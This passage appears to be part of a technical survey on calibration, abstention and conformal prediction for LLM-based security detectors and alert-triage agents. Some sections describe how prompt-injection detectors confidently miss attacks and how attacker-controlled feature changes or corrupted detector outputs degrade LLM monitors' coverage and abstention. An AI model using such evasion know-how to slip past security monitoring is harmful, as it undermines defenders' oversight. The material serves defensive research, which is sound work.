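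Mezzi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 350 attack reports averaging about 3,000 words. The model filled in a form with the campaign (attacker group and start date), the attacker group, the identifiers of the exploited vulnerabilities, and the method of entry. The researchers calculated the model's confidence in each field by multiplying the probabilities of the field's tokens.

| Field | ECE, plain prompt | ECE, examples in prompt | ECE, fine-tuned |
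|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Attacker group | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Method of entry | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Adding examples worsened calibration in every field, and fine-tuning worsened it in all but one. With the plain prompt, the method-of-entry field had the lowest ECE of the four but the highest Brier score, 0.46.

The exact values call for some caution. In a related task, where the fine-tuned model had to recall each group's methods from memory, the Brier score was 1.00. A score that high means essentially every answer was wrong at full confidence, so the ECE should also have been about 1, but the paper gives 0.87.

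Multiplying probabilities also penalises long answers. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, however certain the model is of the name as a whole. This affects a domain or file path in a rationale, but not a one-word verdict. The differences between fields do carry over to detection. A well-calibrated verdict doesn't show that the confidence attached to an indicator or an ATT&CK technique is also well calibrated, so each field needs its own test, as does each change to the examples in the prompt.

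### Agreement between runs

Siddiq and colleagues report an ECE of almost zero for confidence based on repeated sampling, but the result is circular. They defined confidence as the share of a task's 20 programs that passed the security tests, so they used the correct answers to calculate it. Those answers aren't available for a new file.

A detector can only count how often its own verdicts agree across repeated runs, which measures stability. A model that makes the same mistake in every run has 100% agreement. Ten runs also allow only eleven possible shares of "malicious" verdicts, which is too coarse to distinguish a 99% chance from 99.9%. Agreement may still be informative, but it first needs to be tested on labelled files, just like a confidence figure the model writes.

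### Correcting the numbers

If a detector's confidence is systematically wrong, an operator can recalibrate it, which means correcting it with a formula fitted to labelled artifacts. The three common methods work on a score z, usually the log-odds of the original probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)).

Temperature scaling divides z by one fitted number, T. If T is 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. A probability of 0.5 stays the same for any T, so this method can't correct a detector that overestimates the probability of "malicious" across the whole range.

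Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and converts az + b back into a probability, where z is the original score. Adding b shifts every score in the same direction, which corrects scores that are consistently too high or too low.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, instead of a fixed formula. It can follow an irregular pattern of errors, but it needs more labelled artifacts, because when there are few, its steps fit chance variation.

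An operator can apply the same correction to the confidence scores a closed model writes, since it requires only those scores and the correct answers. If the model writes 0.95 for nearly everything, though, the correction can only replace that score with another constant.

Basciano and colleagues tried all three methods on validation files and kept the best one for each detector. The Brier scores below are for the corrected probabilities.

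| Detector | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM-8B, direct verdict question | 0.7194 | 0.3691 | 0.0479 | 0.2060 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct verdict question | 0.7388 | 0.3025 | 0.0164 | 0.1833 |
| Classifier without a language model | 0.9901 | 0.0184 | 0.0139 | 0.0310 |
| CLM-8B, trained readout | 0.9943 | 0.0124 | 0.0060 | 0.0262 |

Isotonic regression calibrated CLM-8B's direct verdict much better than Platt scaling, which reduced the ECE only to 0.1024. However, the scores for malicious and benign files still overlapped heavily. The corrected Qwen3-8B is almost as well calibrated as the classifier without a language model, but its Brier score is about six times as high.

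All three methods keep the order of the scores, apart from ties that isotonic regression can create. A benign installer that scored above a password stealer before the correction won't score below it afterwards. A detector can therefore be well calibrated and still give useless verdicts. On a test with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, a detector that outputs 50% for every file has an ECE of zero.

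Something close to this seems to have happened in the code study. When GPT-4o-mini listed possible vulnerabilities before stating its confidence, its ECE fell from 0.55 at temperature 0 to about 0.07 at high temperatures. But at temperature 1, its Brier score was 0.12. Since 12% of the programs were secure, stating 12% for every program would have scored slightly better, at 0.11.

Confidence can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this separation by AUROC when models judged AI-written text. Two versions of the open model Laya scored 0.48 to 0.53, which is chance level, and Jev scored 0.75 to 0.88. Rescaling Laya's confidence scores without changing their order would not make them useful there.

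### Corrections that do not travel

A correction fitted on one kind of data may not suit another. *SecJev* (2026) trained decision models for security tasks and fitted a temperature on security data. On general tasks, the smallest model then had an ECE of 21.10%, compared with 4.19% for the model it started from.

Local fitting works better, but not equally well for every model. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026), Platt scaling fitted on half the data from one task cut Laya's ECE on the other half from 0.22 to 0.027, and Jev's from 0.21 to 0.10.

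Jev's calibration varies widely by task. Its ECE was 0.068 on the agent decisions in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, 0.159 on the phishing emails and 0.541 on a collection of prompt-injection attempts, the last reported in a study by Lan and colleagues that Basciano and colleagues cite. A vendor's statement that a model is calibrated therefore means little without the supporting data. According to *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), even optimising a model for calibration can't guarantee calibrated answers on different data.

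### How a low average can hide confident errors

Suppose a detector gives 5,000 files a 2% probability of being malicious, and 100 of them are. The bin containing these files is perfectly calibrated and adds nothing to the ECE. But all 100 could be copies of one new password stealer, and the detector would then have called every copy benign with 98% confidence.

Liu (2026) evaluated decision models on security decisions for AI agents. According to *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), the results show that a low average calibration error can hide attacks that a model labelled safe with high confidence.

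Kisielewicz and colleagues then measured the problem on web requests by removing one family of attacks at a time from the data used for training, recalibration and thresholds, and testing the detectors on that family. One family was path traversal, in which a request uses sequences such as "../" to reach files outside the permitted folder. Over ten training runs, ModernBERT, a small language model trained as a classifier, gave 37% to 60% of these requests a probability below 0.05 of being an attack. Other recalibration methods didn't remove these confident misses. Every trained detector made confident misses on at least one missing family, but Jev and Clef, another hosted decision model, rarely did. Those two models' training data is undisclosed and may have included the same public attacks.

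Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. A detector might state 90% confidence in every verdict and be right in all 500 of its "benign" verdicts but only 400 of its 500 "malicious" ones. It is right 90% of the time overall, so the ECE of its confidence is zero, even though it is overconfident in its "malicious" verdicts and too cautious in its "benign" ones. If the tester converts confidence into the probability of malice, as *JEV vs. LLMs* did with phishing, the ECE becomes 0.10.

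The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For example, a detector might give 100 verdicts at 0.91 confidence, all correct, and 100 at 0.99, of which 90 are correct. With ten equal bins, both groups fall between 0.9 and 1.0, where the average confidence and the share correct are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. Twenty equal bins separate the two groups, and the ECE is 0.09. The wider bin also hides that the more confident verdicts were less reliable.

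Narrow bins, by contrast, can show gaps by chance because they hold few cases. In a bin of ten cases with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.9, the gap between confidence and accuracy still averages about 0.07. Basciano and colleagues used 15 bins, while the phishing and code studies used ten, so small differences between their ECEs are not meaningful.

### When malicious files become rarer

Most tests contain about as many malicious artifacts as benign ones, unlike live traffic. A probability calibrated at one base rate is wrong at another, but an operator can convert it using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not.

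Suppose a detector is calibrated on a test set where half the files are malicious, and it gives a file a 0.90 probability of being malicious. The odds were 1 to 1 before the detector examined the file and 9 to 1 afterwards, so the score multiplied the odds by 9. This factor is the likelihood ratio, meaning that malicious files get this score nine times as often as benign ones. In live traffic with a 1% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1 in 12, about 8%.

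| Probability calibrated at a 50% base rate | At 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A model that writes its confidence to two decimal places can't give any value between 0.99 and 1.00. This gap matters when only 1% of cases are real threats. If a detector is right 99% of the time on both threats and harmless cases, a case it flags has only an even chance of being a threat, so the gap covers the whole range from an even chance to certainty. Testing such high figures also takes many cases, because a detector that is right 99.9% of the time makes only about one error in 1,000.

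The conversion assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same, but it changes if attackers alter their malware or if ordinary live files look more suspicious than the benign test files. Hakim and colleagues' classifiers had the second problem with newer emails, where a flag was much weaker evidence of phishing than it had been with the old emails.

The confidence figure that a prompted model writes isn't tied to any base rate. The operator has to calibrate it on labelled artifacts, a known share of which are malicious, before converting it to another base rate.

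### What a calibration report should contain

A buyer or operator needs enough detail to tell whether a published figure applies to their own traffic:

- The exact model version, prompt and evidence format, and the source of the confidence number. The report should also state how it treated failed requests and unreadable replies. *JEV vs. LLMs*, for example, counted an unreadable confidence as 0.5.
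- The number of malicious and benign artifacts, where they came from and when, and the base rate at which the probabilities are calibrated.
- ECE with its bins, the number of cases in each bin, and a chart of confidence against the share right, which shows where the errors lie and in which direction.
- The Brier score and AUROC, so that nobody mistakes a calibrated detector for one that separates the classes.
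- Results before and after recalibration, with the method and the separate files used to fit it.
- Results for malicious and benign artifacts separately, and for each attack type. The most useful figure is the share of each type that received a very low probability of malice, such as below 5%.
- A test on attack types that were absent from training and recalibration, as in Kisielewicz and colleagues' study.

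The report also needs a date. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a calibrated system still accepted confident security errors. The paper recommends validating thresholds on the organisation's own data and repeating the checks periodically.

Counts matter most in the results by attack type, where the samples are smallest. If a test includes 20 files of one type and none is a confident miss, the true rate of confident misses could still be as high as 14%.

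## When a detector should abstain, and how to design the rule

After examining a file, a detector can close the case as harmless, block the file, or abstain and pass the case to a person. The right choice depends on how likely the file is to be malicious and how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so even a well-calibrated probability isn't enough to decide.

### The cheapest of three actions

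*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) traces classifier abstention to Chow's optimal rejection rule, which chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a miss costs 5,000, a false block costs 50 and a review costs 20. These figures are invented, and real ones vary by company and kind of artifact. If p is the probability that a file is malicious and the reviewer is always right, closing the case costs 5,000p on average, blocking costs 50(1 − p) and reviewing costs 20.

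Closing is cheaper than reviewing when 5,000p < 20, which means p is below 0.004. Blocking is cheaper than reviewing when 50(1 − p) < 20, which means p is above 0.6. Between those values, a person should review the file.

| Probability of malice | Cost of closing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 49.95 | 20 | Close |
| 0.02 | 100 | 49 | 20 | Review |
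| 0.3 | 1,500 | 35 | 20 | Review |
| 0.9 | 4,500 | 5 | 20 | Block |

The review band is highly asymmetrical. Even a file with a 2% chance of being malicious goes to a person, because a miss is a hundred times as harmful as a false block. A rule that reviewed only the files near 50% and closed everything lower would leave dangerous files unreviewed.

Without a reviewer, the detector should switch from closing to blocking at a probability of about 0.0099, where each action has an expected cost of about 49.50. A review that costs more than that is never worthwhile. If a team has more cases than its reviewers can handle, it can raise the review cost in the formula until they can handle the queue.

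Singh and colleagues also calculate a break-even price per review for the whole queue by dividing the saving from avoided errors by the number of deferred cases. If deferring 500 files prevents five misses and 40 false blocks, saving 27,000 before review costs, the break-even price is 54 per review.

### When the probability or the reviewer is wrong

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose a detector gives each of 1,000 files a 0.002 probability of being malicious, but 20 of them are malicious. The rule closes all 1,000, and the missed files cost 100,000, whereas reviewing the whole group would have cost 20,000. Yet the group's calibration gap is only 1.8 percentage points, which would look excellent in a calibration report.

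A model that writes its confidence to two decimal places can't express the lower threshold of 0.004. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.4% of closed files are malicious, a tester has to label about 750 of them and find none malicious. The model's probabilities also need to be recalibrated for the base rate of malicious files in live traffic.

Singh and colleagues add the expected cost of reviewers' mistakes to the price of a review. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, a review costs 20 + 0.05 × [5,000p + 50(1 − p)].

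This barely raises the threshold for closing, from 0.004 to about 0.005, but it lowers the threshold for blocking from 0.6 to about 0.09. A reviewer who clears one malicious file in 20 adds an average loss of 250 per malicious file, which blocking avoids. At a probability of 0.3, the expected loss is now about 97 for review and 35 for blocking. If the reviewer is wrong more than about 30% of the time, review never has the lowest expected loss.

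### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the detector decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A detector that decides 800 of 1,000 files and gets eight wrong has 80% coverage and 1% selective risk.

A risk-coverage curve shows how a detector's error rate changes with the share of cases it decides. The tester sorts the cases by the detector's confidence, starts with the most confident ones, and records the error rate while adding the rest in order. If the confidence is informative, the error rate starts low and rises. If the curve is flat, the deferred cases are no harder than the rest, and abstaining reduces the number of cases the detector decides without lowering its error rate.

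Selective risk can mislead when malware is rare. If one file in a hundred is malicious, a detector that calls everything benign has full coverage and a selective risk of 1%, yet it misses all the malware. Basciano and colleagues therefore gave benign and malicious files equal weight. For each detector, they used validation files to choose lower and upper score thresholds that let it decide as many files as possible at a selective risk of 1%. The detector then deferred every test file that scored between the two.

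| Detector | Coverage | Actual selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| CLM-8B, direct verdict question | No workable band | – |
| Qwen3-8B, direct verdict question | No workable band | – |
| Kev-0.8B, direct verdict question | No workable band | – |
| decider-2b, direct verdict question | 4.60% | 3.63% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, direct verdict question | 16.01% | 3.10% |
| Classifier without a language model | 74.81% | 1.49% |
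| CLM-8B, trained readout | 92.36% | 1.32% |
| S1Mal | 93.98% | 1.56% |

For three of the five direct-verdict detectors, no pair of thresholds met the target. One of them was Qwen3-8B, even though its recalibrated probabilities were off by less than two percentage points on average. An abstention band works only if the highest scores belong almost entirely to malware and the lowest almost entirely to benign files. If benign files make up 3% of even the highest-scoring group, deferring everything below it still leaves an error rate of 3%.

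None of the detectors that found a band met the 1% target on the test files. The trained readout came close, but the two direct-verdict detectors made more than three times as many errors as the target allowed. An error rate that meets the target on validation files is therefore only an estimate of the risk in use.

How a detector ranks its confidence also matters. Basciano and colleagues also ranked files by their distance from the ordinary decision threshold and drew risk-coverage curves from that ranking. On those curves, the trained readout's error rate reached 4.58%, because malware with a very benign score counted among its most confident decisions. Choosing the two ends of the band together gave much better results.

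### Escalating nearly everything

Abstention can become very expensive when a detector misses attacks with high confidence. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 inputs, 88.2% of them attacks. A fast model decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to GPT-5.5 for review.

With the decision model Jev as the fast model, the combined system had to escalate 92.55% of inputs to miss no more than 1% of attacks. With two versions of Prompt Guard 2, a small specialised classifier, the figures were 91.89% and 92.45%. At a cut-off of 0.5, Jev alone missed 64.9% of attacks and gave those an average attack probability of 0.163, so a rule that escalates the most uncertain inputs first reaches many of them late. Temperature scaling didn't reduce Prompt Guard's escalation rate because it doesn't change the order in which inputs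 are escalated.

Lan and colleagues found the crossing point using the test labels, so the 92.55% describes only this test. An operator would have to choose the threshold in advance and might do worse.

The reviewer was also poorly suited to this purpose. Lan and colleagues had set its threshold to avoid misses, and it flagged 98.6% of the benign inputs in its calibration set. As a result, the system that combined it with Jev flagged 45.84% of benign inputs. A better reviewer would reduce those false alarms, but it couldn't catch attacks that Jev let through without review.

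The result of the study's penalty example depends heavily on the base rate. The example assigns a penalty of 100 to a miss, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a review. The Jev system then averages 1.35 per input, while blocking every input would average about 0.12 because so few are benign. Blocking everything would make no sense on ordinary traffic, where most inputs are harmless.

*Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early research on decision models, reports that escalating to a stronger model recovers little when that model makes the same errors. It also reports that escalation thresholds chosen on one set of items did not hold up on new items for every fallback model.

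### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that an ordinary confidence threshold lacks. It turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible labels, and the detector acts only when exactly one label remains. The usual version works as follows:

1. Collect labelled files that the model didn't train on, and choose an acceptable error rate. This example uses 99 files and 5%.
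2. Give each file a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A confident right answer scores near 0, and a confident wrong one scores near 1.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of files and α is the error rate. Here it is the 95th smallest. Suppose that score is 0.70.
4. For a new file, keep every label that would score 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

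If the model gives a new file 80% for malicious and 20% for benign, only "malicious" remains in the set and the detector acts. At 60% and 40%, both labels remain, so the case goes to a person. With a stricter cut-off, such as 60%, a file at 55% and 45% would have an empty set, and the detector would defer that case too.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 95% of the time if the new file comes from the same source as the 99 calibration files. In that case, the new file's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor and its probabilities are uncalibrated, but a poor model produces more sets with two labels, which gives reviewers more work.

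The argument holds only if the new file and the calibration files are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. In practice, future files have to resemble the calibration files.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The 95% is an average over all files, so coverage can be much lower for the rare class, which for a malware detector is the malware. Singh and colleagues describe how a system can reach 90% coverage overall by covering 96% of the common class and less than 1% of the rare one.

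The fix is to calculate a separate cut-off for each label, using only calibration files with that label. On 15 datasets from fields such as credit, fraud and medicine, this raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points. But the method needs enough examples of each class. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 malicious calibration files. If one live file in a thousand is malicious, collecting that many means labelling about 99,000 files. Malware from a public collection is much easier to find but may not resemble what the company receives.

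The guarantee can also hold when the detector is often wrong about the cases it decides. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) tested six open language models on matching attack traffic to ATT&CK techniques, using conformal prediction to decide when to act. With errors limited to a target of 5% of all alerts, the models correctly labelled an average of 83.4% of alerts without human help. But on one dataset, Gemma-2 9B acted on only 9.9% of alerts and got 36.3% of those wrong. It still met the target because those errors made up only about 3.6% of all alerts.

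A detector that never acts would also meet the target. Li therefore proposes a minimum share of cases that the detector must decide. If it acts on at least 80% of alerts and wrongly labels at most 5% of all alerts, then it correctly labels at least 75% of all alerts, and at most 6.25% of its decisions are wrong.

The models in this test chose among a handful of techniques, and every alert was a real attack, so the results don't show how safely such a system could close false alarms.

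### Attackers and drift

Attackers have reason to make future cases unlike the calibration cases. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) set a cut-off for 95% coverage and then randomly changed features that an attacker controls, such as packet counts and connection length. After these changes, the prediction sets for a fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B contained the correct label about 84% of the time on one dataset, 36% to 39% on another and 8% to 9% on a third.

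One proposed repair is to calibrate on traffic with the same kind of changes. This brought coverage back to about 95% on all three datasets, but on the second dataset the average prediction set contained more than four of the five possible labels, so nearly all the cases would still need human review.

The repair also assumes that the defender knows what the attacker will do. When the simulated attacker tried 20 changes and kept the one that most reduced the model's probability for the correct label, coverage on that dataset fell to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and 76% to 79% for Qwen3-8B.

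A stronger fix is to give the model only features that the attacker can't change, directly or indirectly. None of 180 attack attempts changed the inputs to these restricted models, so their answers stayed the same. Their accuracy on ordinary traffic was 86% to 92%, compared with more than 99% for models that used all the features. A phishing detector restricted this way would have very little to use, though it might still have facts from the company's own records, such as whether anyone there has written to the sender before.

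Ordinary change can break the assumption even without an attacker. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) tested classifiers calibrated on one dataset with traffic from another. Their label sets never contained the correct label, even where the model's top answer was right 78% of the time, because the old cut-off left 96% to 100% of the sets empty. Similarly, in Li's triage study, Qwen-3 8B made no wrong attributions when it used a cut-off from a different dataset, but it deferred 95.7% of alerts.

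An operator would quickly notice if a detector deferred every case. A new malware family that the model confidently labels benign is more dangerous because it doesn't raise the abstention rate. To find such misses, the operator has to label a random sample of the cases the detector closed.

That sample also matters for recalibration. Li suggests adaptive methods that update the calibration data as traffic changes, but did not test them on alert triage. If the new labels come only from cases that people reviewed, the new calibration set will leave out the cases in which the detector was confident. The number of labels need not be large, since 200 labelled attacks worked almost as well as 800 in the triage study.

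An agent that makes several decisions needs a stricter error target for each one. If each of three steps can be wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error can be as high as 15%. To guarantee that this chance is at most 10%, without knowing how the errors are related, the agent has to meet a target of about 3.3% at each step, so it will defer more often.

### Deferring when tools disagree

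A detector can also decide when to defer by comparing several sources instead of relying on one model's confidence. Saul and colleagues did this with the behaviour rules that Gemini had written. Many of the rules described the same behaviour, so they grouped similar ones and counted how many groups matched each file. They labelled a file benign if it matched no groups and malicious if it matched more than six. Files that matched one to six groups went to Gemini for a verdict.

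This lowered the average false positive rate from 1.60% with the rules alone to 0.24%, while recall fell from 94.2% to 93.6%. Gemini received only the files with some suspicious behaviour, and it could clear many that the rules would have flagged. The weak point is malware that matches no rule, because the system closes it without further analysis.

Trident, the full system, adds a conventional classifier to cover that gap. It queries Gemini only when the classifier and the rules don't agree, which includes cases where the rules are uncertain. If the rules are uncertain and the classifier and Gemini disagree, the classifier's score decides the verdict. The score must reach 0.99 to overrule a benign verdict from Gemini, but only 0.5 to confirm a malicious one. Only 1.20% of decisions needed this tie-break. Trident never abstains by referring a case to a person, so its low error rates don't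 depend on a perfect human reviewer.

Disagreement is less useful if the tools themselves have failed. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) gave language models the outputs of four intrusion detectors and corrupted up to three of them so that they reported the same wrong answer. The study's remedy, conflict-aware verification, ignores the detectors' reported confidence and gives each an equal vote. It also compares the traffic with labelled examples to see which type of traffic it most resembles. If the vote is sufficiently divided or the comparison doesn't support the winning answer, either a fixed rule or a language model checks the case further and then gives a verdict or abstains.

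The table shows accuracy for the two main models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with each abstention counted as an error.

| Corrupted detectors | Language model alone | Verification, fixed rule | Verification, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 97% to 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 of 4 | 50% to 72% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 of 4 | 16% to 34% | 100% | 89% to 92% |
| 3 of 4 | 0% to 8% | 80% to 83% | 84% to 88% |

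On normal traffic, the system sent only 0.4% of cases to the language model. The model did better than the fixed rule only when three detectors were corrupted, and part of that advantage was not statistically significant.

These results make the system look better than it should, because the comparison with labelled examples was always right on its own. An operator with a check this accurate would hardly need the four detectors. When Zhang made the check less reliable, its errors carried over to the system. The system still did best when at least two detectors were corrupted, but with one or none corrupted, counting the check as an extra vote worked better.

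### A model that is free to answer "unknown"

The language models that worked alone in Zhang's test could also abstain, but they used the option badly. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 63% of 300 cases where uncorrupted detectors disagreed. A vote weighted by each detector's past reliability was right in at least 99% of those cases, so almost all of the model's abstentions were unnecessary.

Qwen2.5-7B also abstained more often when one corrupted detector gave a wrong answer with higher confidence. It abstained on 1% of cases when that detector reported 50% confidence and on 13% when the detector reported 99%. An attacker who controls one detector could therefore send more work to human analysts without making the model give a wrong answer.

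Models in other fields have the opposite problem and attempt questions they can't answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) asked six open models to decide, before attempting a maths or science question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. With prompting alone, their choices were unreliable, with F1 scores, averaged over the two choices, of 0.49 to 0.74 in maths and 0.42 to 0.55 in science.

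The researchers then had each model attempt every training question five times and used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched the results. The scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.89 in maths and between 0.57 and 0.69 in science, and the models lost almost none of their problem-solving ability. These models had at most 14 billion parameters, and none of the questions concerned security. A similar approach might work for a detector with enough labelled files, but it would have to be tested separately.

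An operator can still measure the coverage and selective risk of a detector that abstains by writing "unknown", but the result is a single point rather than a curve, because a written label has no threshold to adjust.

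## What wrong verdicts cost in alert triage

A security operations centre, the team that handles a company's alerts, closes most of them and escalates the rest for a fuller investigation. Its two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. If a detector escalates a harmless login, an analyst spends some time on it and closes the alert. But if the detector closes an alert about a stolen password, nobody may ever look at it again, and the attacker can carry on.

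With the invented costs in the abstention example, one miss cost as much as 250 reviews. Analysts' time limits how much a team can escalate, even when a ratio like that seems to favour escalating almost everything. According to SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a sponsored paper, a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to give each alert ten minutes. The paper also cites a 2025 survey in which nearly half of all alerts went uninvestigated. When a team can't read its whole queue, false alarms cause misses too, because analysts spend time on them that they needed for a real attack.

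### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company checks 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. The real share may be much lower than this assumed 1%. The table uses the error rates that Saul and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Pro alone and for Trident, which combines Gemini with detection rules and a conventional classifier.

| | Gemini 3 Pro alone | Trident |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 96 | 96 |
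| Malicious files missed | 4 | 4 |
| Benign files flagged | 871 | 3 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10% | 97% |
| The same share if only 0.1% of files are malicious | 1% | 76% |

The two detectors miss about the same number of malicious files, but nine in ten of Gemini's flags are false alarms. Saul and colleagues therefore considered its false positive rate too high for practical use.

The false alarms can also cancel the benefit of high recall. If analysts have time for only 100 of Gemini's 967 flags and choose them at random, they will find about ten malicious files. With Trident, they could investigate all 99 flags and find 96. The median time for a thorough investigation was about 45 minutes in the survey behind a vendor's report, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*. At that pace, investigating Gemini's 871 false alarms would take about 650 hours.

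Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, accounts for this limit by counting only the attacks that a detector finds within a daily budget of false positives. In a simulated company network, simple signature matching found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. Within a budget of 100 a day, it found 1%. A method that combined weak signals about the same person or device, and gave rare signals more weight, found 49% within a budget of 10 a day. When the simulated network grew tenfold and the budget stayed the same, the share of attacks found fell by half.

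### Warnings on nearly half of a marketplace

In the reports that Yang and colleagues collected, skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of skills on ClawHub, or about 38,700. If malicious skills were as common there as in the earlier survey the team cites, about 135 of the analysed skills would have been malicious, and at most one warning in 287 would have been right. The survey may have missed some, but even with ten times as many malicious skills, at most one warning in 29 would have been right.

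A warning this common can't tell a user much, however good the detector is. By Bayes' rule,

P(malicious | warning) = P(malicious) × recall / P(warning).

Even with perfect recall, a skill with a warning would be only 2.2 times (1/0.458) as likely to be malicious as the average skill. Skillspector also reported at least one finding of low risk or above for 91.4% of skills, so such a finding makes a skill at most 1.1 times as likely to be malicious as the average.

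These skillspector warnings do not block skills by themselves. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), ClawScan considers them together with other scanners' results before giving the registry's verdict. But a user who sees a warning on every second skill has good reason to ignore the warnings, and will then also ignore the rare correct one. Security teams call this problem alert fatigue, which *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) links to staff turnover and a higher chance that analysts overlook genuine incidents.

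### How agents investigated 1,247 alerts

Agents that investigate alerts could shorten the queue if they don't close the wrong alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tests this with ALERT-BENCH, an October 2026 benchmark that uses four days of recorded logs. Of its 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack. The rest were mostly routine events, such as successful logins to a mail server.

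An agent that starts from one alert, such as a web server error, can look up other alerts from the same computer, search the logs for an address or user name, count events over time and look for unusual spikes. It then escalates or closes the alert and writes a justification.

The study tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, under five approaches, with the same alerts and search tools each time. The table also includes AIDA, the study's proposed improvement. Some of the counts are calculated from the study's published rates.

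| Approach | How it decides | Attack alerts closed, of 225 | Benign alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Chooses each of up to five searches after seeing the last result | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Reviews and revises its own decision | 115 | 65 |
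| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 | 69 |
| AIDA | Separates searching, criticism and judgement | 7 | 12 |

Even Direct-Prompt, the best of the five approaches, closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The more elaborate approaches did worse and used more tokens. Chain-of-Verification missed 67 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt and used more than six times as many tokens.

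The five approaches often missed different attack alerts. Escalating every alert that at least one approach escalated would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, a recall of 88%. It would also have escalated 143 benign alerts and required five investigations of every alert.

### Where the investigations failed

Many wrong closures followed searches that found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, although it may only mean that the agent searched the wrong period or used the wrong name.

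Across the five approaches, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these closures (18.4%) were wrong. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the test, so closing alerts at random would have been wrong about as often. The empty searches were essentially no evidence that these alerts were benign.

Reviewing a decision in the same context also introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine retrieved no new record and only reinterpreted what it already had.

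None of the five approaches gathered more evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, although a wrong closure does far more harm than a wrong escalation. Four of them gathered less before closing; ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

### What AIDA changes

AIDA divides the work between four components. The Strategist chooses the searches and proposes a verdict. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and records whether it returned records, found nothing or failed. The Adversary checks the proposed verdict against the evidence without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. The Judge decides or asks for more evidence. It can close an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a sufficiently complete search.

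In one case, the Strategist classified seven successful mail logins in three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no connection from outside the company, and that mail programs often reconnect this way. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. Of the alerts it closed, 99.3% were benign. Each investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 cents.

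AIDA's higher recall more likely comes from better searching than from the debate between its components. Only ten of its 225 attack investigations included an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for the other approaches. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may account for part of its lead. The debate does not explain the higher recall. In the full test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a benign alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist working without the Adversary and Judge caught 92.6% of attack alerts, the same share as the full system, though with more false alarms.

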